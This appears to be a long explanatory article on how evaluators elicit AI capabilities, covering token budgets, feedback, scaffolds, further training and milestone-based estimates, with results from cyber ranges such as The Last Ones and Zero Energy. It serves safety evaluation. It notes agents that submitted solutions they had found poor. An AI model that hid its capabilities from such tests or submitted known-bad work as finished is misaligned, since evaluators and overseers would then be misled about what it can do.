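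Within a single attempt, the agent could submit up to 999 answers, and after each one it received a prompt to refine that answer or try something different. In one condition, the agent learned whether each answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct one. In the other, it learned only that the scaffold had saved its answer. To prevent endless loops, the scaffold stopped an attempt when a separate model judged at least three consecutive answers to be equivalent. Each model made five attempts at each task in each condition, for a total of almost 24,000 attempts.

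McFadyen and colleagues added earlier AISI data on two cyber benchmarks, where agents always learned whether they had succeeded. Ten models had tried 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and five had tried The Last Ones, a simulated company network, with up to 100 million.

The table gives the average gain on the five main benchmarks when the budget rose from a typical published limit to the one tested. Because some budgets grew far more than others, the last column gives each gain per tenfold increase in budget.

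| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

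The small gain on Terminal-Bench is misleading because its budget grew by only 37% and all six models were still improving at the limit. The converted rate of about nine points is a rough extrapolation from that small increase, but it is closer to the FrontierMath figure than to the SWE-Bench Pro one. AISI also reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between one and ten million tokens, so a tighter limit would have hidden much of that improvement. On HealthBench, by contrast, 625 times the typical budget added almost nothing, and every model levelled off within the first 16,000 tokens.

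The gain on FrontierMath varied between models by almost as much as the average gain. The two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. But each model made only 60 attempts in total across the 12 problems in each condition, so a single late success is enough to raise *g* to 5.5 and make a curve count as rising. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that the newer models may have been trained on some of these problems, which are public.

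### Knowing whether an answer is correct

Letting agents submit more than one answer raised success on all five benchmarks, from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Correctness feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether an agent eventually succeeded.

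Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam may come from guessing. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions so that agents couldn't work through the options, but other short answers can be guessed in much the same way. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 20, an agent told after each guess whether it was right can find it within 20 guesses without knowing the subject. Agents on this benchmark did keep gaining for 12 or 13 submissions, and most of those submissions were short.

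Whether the feedback is realistic depends on the threat model. Someone breaking into the practice shop can see that the administrator's page has opened, so telling the agent that it has the right flag gives it little new information. Someone who asks a model for a laboratory protocol may have to run the experiment to find out whether the protocol works. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps less where feedback is absent, late or unreliable. Results from cyber tasks may therefore overstate what a larger budget adds in biology.

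Even the condition without feedback is generous, because it counts any correct answer along the way as a success, while a real user would have to pick one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then made it worse, but did not fall at all on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small pilot, letting a model choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

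The rule against repetition may also have flattened some curves. Without feedback, 92% to 100% of attempts on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the agent kept giving the same answer, which was sometimes correct. A larger token limit could have changed little on these benchmarks unless the prompt or scaffold also pushed the agent to try new ideas. On Terminal-Bench, about a third of attempts without feedback ran out of tokens.

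### Splitting a fixed budget

McFadyen and colleagues then used the same attempts to compare one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, estimating pass@10 for the short ones. The last column gives the approximate total budget at which the ten short attempts began to do better than the long one.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Ten do better from (total tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
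| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Short attempts helped most on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, where an agent needs little setup before it can answer. On the other three, an agent must first explore files or run calculations, and splitting the budget helped only near the top of the tested range. An evaluator with five million tokens for a FrontierMath problem would have done better to use them all on one attempt.

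The HealthBench figure needs caution because the model that graded the answers was erratic. Measured against the consensus of two stronger models, its errors had a standard deviation of 0.24, and a score of 0.38 was enough to count as a success. Because pass@10 needs only one attempt above that threshold, lucky grades add more successes than unlucky grades remove. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they go in both directions, but that is true of an average, not of pass@10. If the errors follow a bell curve, an answer that deserves 0.30 would pass about a third of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, far too few to explain the gain.

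Newer models tended to benefit less from splitting the budget. For GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, ten short attempts on FrontierMath did worse than one long attempt. With only six models the trend is tentative, but it suggests that newer models are better at recovering from mistakes within an attempt. The comparison left out the cyber benchmarks, so it doesn't show how an evaluator should divide 50 million tokens on a capture-the-flag task.

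### What newer models do with more tokens

A rising score can mean that a model solves new tasks, or that it solves the same tasks more often. To distinguish the two, McFadyen and colleagues define reach as the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent attempts. On those tasks, they measure reliability as the share of attempts that succeed, and efficiency as the number of output tokens a success takes.

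Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. In a regression on the capture-the-flag tasks, the newest model was an estimated 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to reach a task of average difficulty. On SWE-Bench Pro the difference was only 3.5 points. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench, and efficiency improved on four of the six. The newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest for the capture-the-flag tasks within its reach, and about 40% as many on the 27 of these tasks that every model could reach. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

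Requiring two successes filters out flukes but is too strict for an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can succeed at all. An agent that solves a task in 10% of attempts has only an 8% chance of succeeding at least twice in five, so most such tasks would count as out of reach. An evaluator who reports which tasks are within an agent's reach should therefore also list the tasks with a single success and check whether those successes were genuine.

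### Cyber tasks with 50 million tokens

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* had already found that a larger budget matters for one dangerous capability. AISI and Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, each ran some of their private cyber tasks on models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both shortened the running history so that agents could keep working.

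About 8% of AISI's tasks had no successes until the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of the tested models could complete those tasks. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. Getting from 30% to 35% would then take about 45 million more tokens, nearly doubling the budget. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, since success rates can't exceed 100%, but it explains why they can keep rising slowly over a very wide range of budgets.

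At the 50-million-token limit, an AISI attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 on easy tasks to nearly $100 on a few hard ones. These sums are small for an attacker who wants to break into one system, but an evaluator has to pay them for every task, model and repetition. AISI and Irregular therefore made too few attempts to measure success rates precisely, and AISI could not fully separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. AISI also cites METR results suggesting that the gains may not extend to all software tasks.

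Longer tasks need larger token budgets. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent used to succeed with the time a skilled person would need. Token use grew as a power of human time, with an exponent between roughly 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those figures grow much faster with task length than the fitted exponents imply, so they are a poor guide for setting a limit. Under either estimate, a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and an attack on a real organisation is usually a long task.

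### How the budget changes a time horizon

A time horizon summarises an agent's results as the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Evaluators usually fit a logistic curve to the results, in which the probability of success on a task of human length *h* is

P(*h*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b* ln *h*))).

The constant *b* measures how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, exp((*a* − ln 4)/*b*).

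For the best models on its cyber tasks, AISI estimates that the 80% horizon rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the token limit is raised from 2.5 million to 50 million. Another recent model's horizon rises from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The larger limit also makes progress look faster, with a trend about 60% steeper across the past year's models. If horizons doubled every five months at the lower limit, they would double about every three months at the higher one.

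The 14-hour estimate is much less certain than the direction of the change. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the longest task in the suite would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate is longer than any task it tested. AISI then considered horizons without the 2.5-million-token limit impossible to calculate, because the newest models solved nearly every task. If success never falls as tasks get longer, the data contain almost no information about *b*. AISI's later estimates use a penalised version of the logistic fit, which can produce a finite estimate even then, but that estimate depends partly on the penalty.

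AISI kept the low limit so it could compare new models with old ones. That is reasonable for tracking a trend, as long as nobody treats the result as the most a model can do.

### The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy

Most capture-the-flag tasks test a single skill, while a real attack combines many. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent must attack from start to finish. In The Last Ones, the agent starts with access to a company network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In the tests for *More compute, more capability*, no model completed all 32 steps with a budget below 30 million tokens.

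AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. Each successful attempt completed 32 steps, so the seven failures must have averaged about 18. Pass/fail scoring would not have distinguished those failures from attempts that never got past the first machine.

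AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint may well be better, but if it had the same success rate as the earlier one, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and AISI later put the figure at 3 of 10.

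Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, provides stronger evidence that the newer checkpoint improved. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first Mythos Preview checkpoint and GPT-5.5 in its initial tests never did. The earlier failures are weak evidence about the models' ability to attack industrial systems themselves, because the first checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to them.

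It is less clear whether an even larger budget would help on The Last Ones. AISI expected the first checkpoint to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens because its curve was still rising at that point. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer checkpoint's curve had levelled off by 100 million tokens, at a high average short of full completion, but they had only five attempts. AISI also made fewer attempts beyond ten million tokens for several older models, so the estimates for those models are least certain at the high budgets where late progress would show.

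A model can stall even with a large budget. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave two open-weight models 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending about as far along as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. At list prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore buy about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts won't help if the model always stalls at the same step.

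Newer models have since solved a harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 73.1 million tokens, 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A limit of 50 million tokens would have ended at least half of that model's successful runs before they succeeded.

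A wrongly configured router made the task somewhat easier than AISI intended by letting the agents reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, which The Last Ones lacked, but neither range had defenders who investigated alarms and responded. The lack of defenders favours long attempts in particular, because an agent can keep retrying failed steps, using only tokens, without giving anyone another chance to notice it. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours.

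## How much can better tools, prompts and further training add?

A larger budget lets an agent work for longer, but an evaluator can also change the agent's tools, prompt and model. In the practice web shop, an example with invented numbers, two small changes of this kind raised the success rate from 10% to 63%. In real experiments, the results have ranged from no measurable gain to a sixfold improvement, and much of the difference depends on how well the developer had already trained the model to act as an agent.

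### Converting a gain into training compute

Ten extra points may represent very different amounts of progress on a mathematics test and on a programming test. To make such gains comparable, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measure each by the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* scores *p* on its own and *p*\* with a new tool or prompt. If a model without the enhancement would need compute *C*′ to reach *p*\*, the compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

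They ran no experiments of their own, and the published results they used often gave only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute, so on those tests the tools helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

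Where no such pair of models existed, Davidson and colleagues assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. In one mathematics experiment, a model trained with 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher, while a better way of training the verifier (a second model that rates candidate answers) added 8 points. The gain from the better verifier training is therefore 200^(8/20), or about 8. The same assumption gives a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting, and the researchers concede that some of these figures look implausibly high.

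The table gives some of their estimates. The last column compares the cost of producing an answer with and without the enhancement.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on three kinds of test | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
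| A prompt to think step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| An agent that searches over possible actions | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the enhancements improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. But a calculator helps only with arithmetic, so a factor of 20 there is little evidence about the model's other abilities. Gains from different enhancements also don't simply add up. On one set of programming problems, six successive enhancements raised a model's solve rate from 6.7% to 12.2%, and two of the six accounted for all of the net gain. Many of these techniques taught a model to follow instructions or use tools, which developers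 now do before release. An evaluator who added a factor of 20 to a model that has already had that training would risk counting the same gain twice.

The costs matter more for safety than the exact factors. The compute for training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million at the time. One percent of that is $500,000, and some of the enhancements cost less than 0.01%, or under $5,000. Far more people can afford those sums than can afford to train a leading model. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, in which protections start at a measured capability below the level considered dangerous.

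### What METR could add to GPT-4

METR measured the two parts of the gap separately in its 2024 experiment. It assembled 195 fairly easy tasks, such as small programming jobs, server repairs and questions that require web research, and did not use them while developing its agents. Before OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to follow instructions, the model solved 5% of the tasks with METR's simplest scaffold and a worked example in the prompt. OpenAI's June 2023 version solved 30% with the same scaffold.

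METR then tried to improve on the June version without changing the model OpenAI supplied. It added tools, rewrote the prompts and had the model propose eight actions at each step. A reward model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one. Together, these changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Each score has a margin of about 6 points, so if the errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from zero to about 16 points. OpenAI's own training had raised the score by roughly as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did in METR's best scaffold.

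The 25-point gain from training is probably an overestimate. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. It also left out some kinds of task on which a similar agent had scored zero, and leaving these out tends to exaggerate the differences between agents. The 8-point gain may be an underestimate for dangerous work. METR could train the model only through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and few of its tasks involved dangerous skills, on which the developer may have left more room for improvement. A scaffold can also lower performance. Two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

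*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) credits METR's 2024 work with showing that elicitation makes a much larger difference than a new model version. This experiment supports a weaker claim, that a developer's training can matter about as much as a new model generation. Better tools and prompts mattered much less.

*Frontier Lag* also illustrates how small losses could multiply. If nine features of a test set-up each preserve 90% of a model's performance, and their effects are independent, only 39% remains. Using factors from published comparisons, the paper gets about 12%. That figure is hard to use because four of the factors also involve a change of model, as Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge. The factor labelled "tools", for instance, compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o in the same scaffold, so it measures the difference between the two models.

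### Two weeks with o1

A scaffold that suits one kind of model may not suit another. OpenAI's *o1 system card* describes METR's tests of o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August 2024 and the later version on 3 September, and its testing ended on 9 September.

In METR's basic scaffold, both o1 models struggled to use tools and respond to feedback, although they wrote sensible plans and good short programs. METR then built a scaffold around those strengths, in which the o1 models advised other models and the agent chose among several options at each step. The new agents performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model METR had tested, had in the basic scaffold. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models. Some of the improvement may come from the models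 that received the advice, so the result reflects the combined system more than o1 alone.

METR concluded that the o1 models had not outperformed the best public model, but it could not confidently set an upper bound on their capabilities. A little work on the scaffold had already produced a large gain, and only a small share of the remaining failures seemed to come from fundamental limits of the model. METR expected that more computation or a little fine-tuning would raise the scores further. It could not tell from the test results whether another month of work would have produced a much better agent or confirmed that the existing one was already good.

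In OpenAI's own tests, success on a task sometimes depended entirely on the scaffold. o1-preview found a published genome in an online database in all ten attempts with one of OpenAI's scaffolds, but in none of ten with a web-browsing scaffold from the testing company Ranger. When the task was to place an order on a supplier's website, o1-mini succeeded every time with Ranger's scaffold and never with OpenAI's. An evaluator who chose one scaffold for its average score would have recorded a complete failure on a task that the same model could do every time. Trying several scaffolds and keeping the best result on each task is a better way to learn what a model can do.

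Late changes in training also raised scores. Given 12 attempts at each capture-the-flag task, a near-final version of o1-preview solved 26.7% of the high-school tasks and 2.5% of the professional ones, while the final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%. The final version did about as well as a version without the additional safety training, so part of the rise may be the recovery of performance that an earlier round of safety training had suppressed. A test of the near-final version would have understated the capabilities of the model OpenAI released.

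### Do commercial coding tools beat a plain scaffold?

Developers have since put great effort into their own scaffolds, especially Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which programmers use every day. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that such tools, more than better models, account for much of the recent gain in what AI can do in practice. It objects that METR's time horizons don't capture this gain because METR tests models in a scaffold that is almost certainly worse than these tools.

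METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests that objection on two models. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It had measured GPT-5 with Triframe, in which copies of the model suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them before each step. METR then repeated the measurements with Claude Code for Opus 4.5 and Codex for GPT-5.

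To allow for chance, METR resampled its results many times and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex came out ahead of Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also checked whether Claude Code needed more tokens, but raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result.

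One reason may be that these tools are designed for work in which a user keeps checking in. GPT-5 with Codex sometimes ended an attempt by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code sometimes finished its to-do list, found that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. A programmer would have intervened in both cases. The tools could therefore have helped programmers a great deal without improving results on METR's tasks, where the agent works alone.

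METR doesn't claim that its scaffolds are the best possible. Its versions of the commercial tools were somewhat unpolished, and it thinks that extra prompting against giving up early could moderately improve them. A variant of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained for Codex might also do better in Codex, though METR doubts that it would more than double the time horizon. Time horizon estimates are also imprecise. For a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Comparing scaffolds on the same tasks may be more precise than that range suggests, but it could still miss a modest advantage for one of them.

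Even without a gain on average, the choice of scaffold matters for each model. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe, which METR originally built for o1-preview. An evaluator who used the same scaffold for both would have put one model at a disadvantage.

### A test that changes along with the agents

Teams that reuse an old benchmark often change the test as well as the elicitation, so changes in scores may not reflect better elicitation alone. *InterCode* (2023) introduced a set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks from picoCTF, a high-school-level practice platform. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) used the same set but fixed technical faults in the software and left out some tasks that nobody could solve. Google DeepMind had also left out some tasks in its own tests.

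Both changes are sensible, since a task with no solution measures nothing, but they make scores harder to compare. If 15 of the 100 tasks were impossible, an agent that solved all the others would score 85% on the original set and 100% on the repaired one. The number of guesses allowed also affects scores. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026), which still uses the set for small models, allows an agent that submits a wrong flag to revise its approach and try again. To measure how much of a gain comes from elicitation, an evaluator has to run the old and new agents on the same tasks under the same rules.

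### Does further training add abilities or make rare successes common?

Further training takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, an automatic check rewards the successful ones, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely.

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from. Suppose training includes ten rounds of eight attempts at each task. If the model's success rate on a task is 1%, it has a 55% chance of succeeding at least once in those 80 attempts. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is 0.8%, and the model will have to improve on that task through what it learns from other tasks.

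In 2025, Yue and colleagues argued, based on mathematics problems, that such training makes rare successes more frequent without adding new abilities. Their trained models did better than the originals when each had only a few attempts, but the pass@k curves converged as *k* grew. The trained models seemed to have become more reliable at problems the originals could already solve occasionally. Milletarì and Kundu found much the same effect from further training on business tasks.

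If that holds in general, evaluators can estimate the effect of training without training the model. A model that solves a task in 2% of attempts has a pass@100 of 87%, and after training its single-attempt success rate might approach that figure. If the model never solves a task in thousands of attempts, training would probably not enable it to.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents follow the same pattern. An agent can use the result of one action to choose the next, and extra attempts don't replace this. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, it must first look up the director, then search for that person. An agent limited to one search will generally fail, however often it tries, unless it already knows or guesses the answer.

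Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most *T* rounds of tool use. They estimate it for each value of *T* with the usual pass@k formula. An evaluator can vary *k* and *T* separately to see whether an agent needs more attempts or longer ones.

Zhai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, a tool for searching ten paragraphs of text per question. They trained one copy by supervised fine-tuning and another by reinforcement learning, on the same 200 questions. Each version then made 64 attempts at each of 300 test problems. Of these, 100 were mathematics problems without the search tool, 100 needed two independent searches, and 100 needed a second search that depended on the first. The table shows the success rates on the last group, with up to five searches per attempt.

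| Model | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% | 53.5% | 67.5% | 77% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 27.4% | 48.9% | 64.1% | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.5% | 54.1% | 69.0% | 81% |

As the number of attempts increased, the model trained by reinforcement learning went from slightly behind the original to 4 points ahead. If the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues had held here, its advantage would have shrunk with more attempts. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends what agents can do, at least on tasks whose steps depend on one another.

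The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The trained model solved five questions that the original never solved, and the original solved one that the trained model never did. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. On the mathematics problems, which were not used in training, the trained model gained three problems and lost three. The result also rose from 78% to 81% during the last part of training. Some of the gain may not come from better use of the search tool, since the success rate in 64 attempts without searches also rose after training, from 3% to 9%.

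It is also hard to show that the original model could not solve the five new questions. Sixty-four failures rule out only success rates above about 4.6%, at 95% confidence. Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as what it could solve with unlimited attempts. But ordinary sampling gives every token some probability, so nearly any model would eventually produce nearly any short answer. Their analysis suggests that training shifted probability towards strategies the original model already used. That is close to what Yue and colleagues describe, except that some of the original model's successes may have been too rare to appear in 64 attempts.

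A rare success is therefore a warning that training might make the task routine. A run of failures is much weaker evidence that training would not help, because even if training only amplifies rare successes, it may amplify some that the evaluator's sample was too small to catch.

### When training makes a model look weaker

The comparison between the two kinds of training is somewhat firmer. On the dependent-search questions, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine that the model trained with supervised fine-tuning missed, and the reverse happened only once. A split that uneven would occur about 2% of the time by chance. But each method had only one full run, on one small model at one temperature, so another run might have given a different result.

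The supervised model seems to have lost much of its variety. In 64 attempts at a question, the original tried an average of 40 different sequences of searches, while the supervised model tried only 15. Its success rate on a single attempt still rose from 18.6% to 39.8% on questions with two separate searches. On questions with dependent searches, it did worse than the original at every number of attempts in the table. An evaluator who tried only supervised training might have concluded that further training couldn't help.

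Allowing more searches can also lower the success rate, even though an agent could leave the extra ones unused. The original model answered 31.6% of the questions involving two separate searches when it could search twice, but only 18.6% when it could search five times. Reinforcement learning removed most of that drop, so an evaluator who trains a model should also retest it with different search limits.

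In these experiments, supervised fine-tuning took only about 12 minutes and reinforcement learning about 55 hours on a single graphics processor. Training a leading model would take far more computing, but a developer that publishes its weights lets anyone else try. Before publishing, it would need to train the model on the dangerous task itself, with at least the effort and skill that the threat model assumes. If the trained model still falls short of dangerous performance, that is better evidence of safety than any number of failures by the model without that training.

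### Does the gap shrink as models improve?

For general computer work, the part of the gap due to the scaffold now looks small for well-understood models. METR's efforts added perhaps 8 points to GPT-4, and commercial tools added nothing measurable to Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. But o1-preview, which came in between, gained a great deal from a small change, so the decline hasn't been steady. The gap seems to widen when a developer trains models in a new way and to narrow once evaluators learn how to use them. Models newer than Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 may behave differently again.

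Better models can also make new kinds of elicitation worthwhile. Davidson and colleagues note that step-by-step prompting usually helps larger models more, and that some other enhancements work only on large enough models. In AISI's cyber tests, newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. So if the evaluator keeps the old token budget, a better model may have a larger elicitation gap even if it depends less on its scaffold.

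The gain from further training is the least certain. GPT-4 gained much more from OpenAI's training than from METR's scaffolds, but that comparison began with a raw model. A released model has already had most of that training for ordinary tasks. It may have had much less for the tasks in a dangerous-capability evaluation, particularly if the developer left them out on purpose. Evaluators can't tell from a good score on software tasks how much a few weeks of specialised training would add.

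## What can a little human help reveal?

Suppose two agents each complete a ten-step task about 0.6% of the time, so their pass/fail scores look the same. The first has a 95% chance of completing each of nine steps and a 1% chance of completing the other. The second has a 60% chance of completing each step. If a person gets the first agent past its hardest step, it succeeds 63% of the time. The same help with any one step raises the second agent's success rate to only 1%. The first agent is therefore much closer to being dangerous, because a better tool, a little training or a human accomplice might get it past the step it usually fails.

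In the practice web shop, an evaluator could help a failing agent in four ways:

- log it in as administrator and see whether it finds the flag from there, so that it starts from a completed earlier stage;
- give it a hint or a subtask, such as finding out which input fields reach the database;
- have it propose several commands and choose the most promising one;
- correct a mistake by hand, such as a misplaced quotation mark in a database query, and let it carry on.

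Some of these forms of help add more of the helper's knowledge than others. Choosing among the agent's own commands adds nothing that the model didn't write itself. A hint can contain anything up to the full solution. An edit can be as small as fixing a quotation mark or as large as rewriting the query, which is the hardest part of the task.

### Multiplying the success rates of stages

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this kind of help to estimate success rates too low to measure by repeating the whole task. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes the methods and tests them on ordinary computer tasks.

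DeepMind's evaluators began with attempts at the whole task. If none succeeded, they turned to the milestone method, which divides the task into stages that the agent must complete in a fixed order. They tested each stage separately, setting up the machine as though the agent had already finished the earlier ones. The estimate for the whole task is the product

P(success) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ,

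where *p*ᵢ is the success rate at stage *i* once all the earlier stages are complete.

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of success at each of a task's two stages, so it completes the whole task once in 400 attempts on average. In 100 full attempts, there is a 78% chance that it never succeeds. About 95 of those attempts fail at the first stage and give no information about the second. If the evaluator instead runs each stage separately 100 times, the agent should succeed about five times at each, and the chance of seeing no successes at one or both stages is only about 1%.

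The variances show the same advantage. For whole attempts, the variance of the estimated rate is 0.0025 × 0.9975/100, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. Each stage's estimate has a variance of *v* = 0.05 × 0.95/100, and the variance of their product is

(0.05² + *v*)² − 0.05⁴ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁶,

which is roughly nine and a half times lower. This comparison assumes that 100 whole attempts cost as much as 100 runs of each stage. If the evaluator can stop a whole attempt as soon as it fails the first stage, the whole attempts cost only about half as much, and the advantage for the same spending shrinks to about five times.

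Højmark and colleagues prove that the milestone method never has a higher variance than running the whole task, provided that each stage gets as many runs as the whole task and the milestones really are necessary.

### Successes that skip a milestone

A precise estimate can still be wrong. Højmark and colleagues built ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo could solve at least occasionally, such as following puzzles through a series of folders or working out who failed to give a present at a Secret Santa exchange. They ran each full task 100 times and each stage 100 times. They started later stages from the agent's own successful runs, whereas DeepMind had used solutions written by people.

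They graded the whole attempts in two ways. The first counted an attempt as a success only if the agent submitted the correct value at every milestone, in order. Under that rule, the milestone method's 97.5% interval contained the measured success rate on nine of the ten tasks. The second counted only the final answer, and under that rule the interval fell below the measured rate on seven tasks.

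Both grades came from the same attempts, so the difference must come from successes that bypassed a milestone. On the folder task, 79 of 100 attempts ended with the right answer, but only 46 had also passed every milestone. The milestone method estimated 39%. Two of the seven misses were smaller than two percentage points, which is well within the error of a rate measured from 100 attempts. The larger misses are much harder to attribute to chance.

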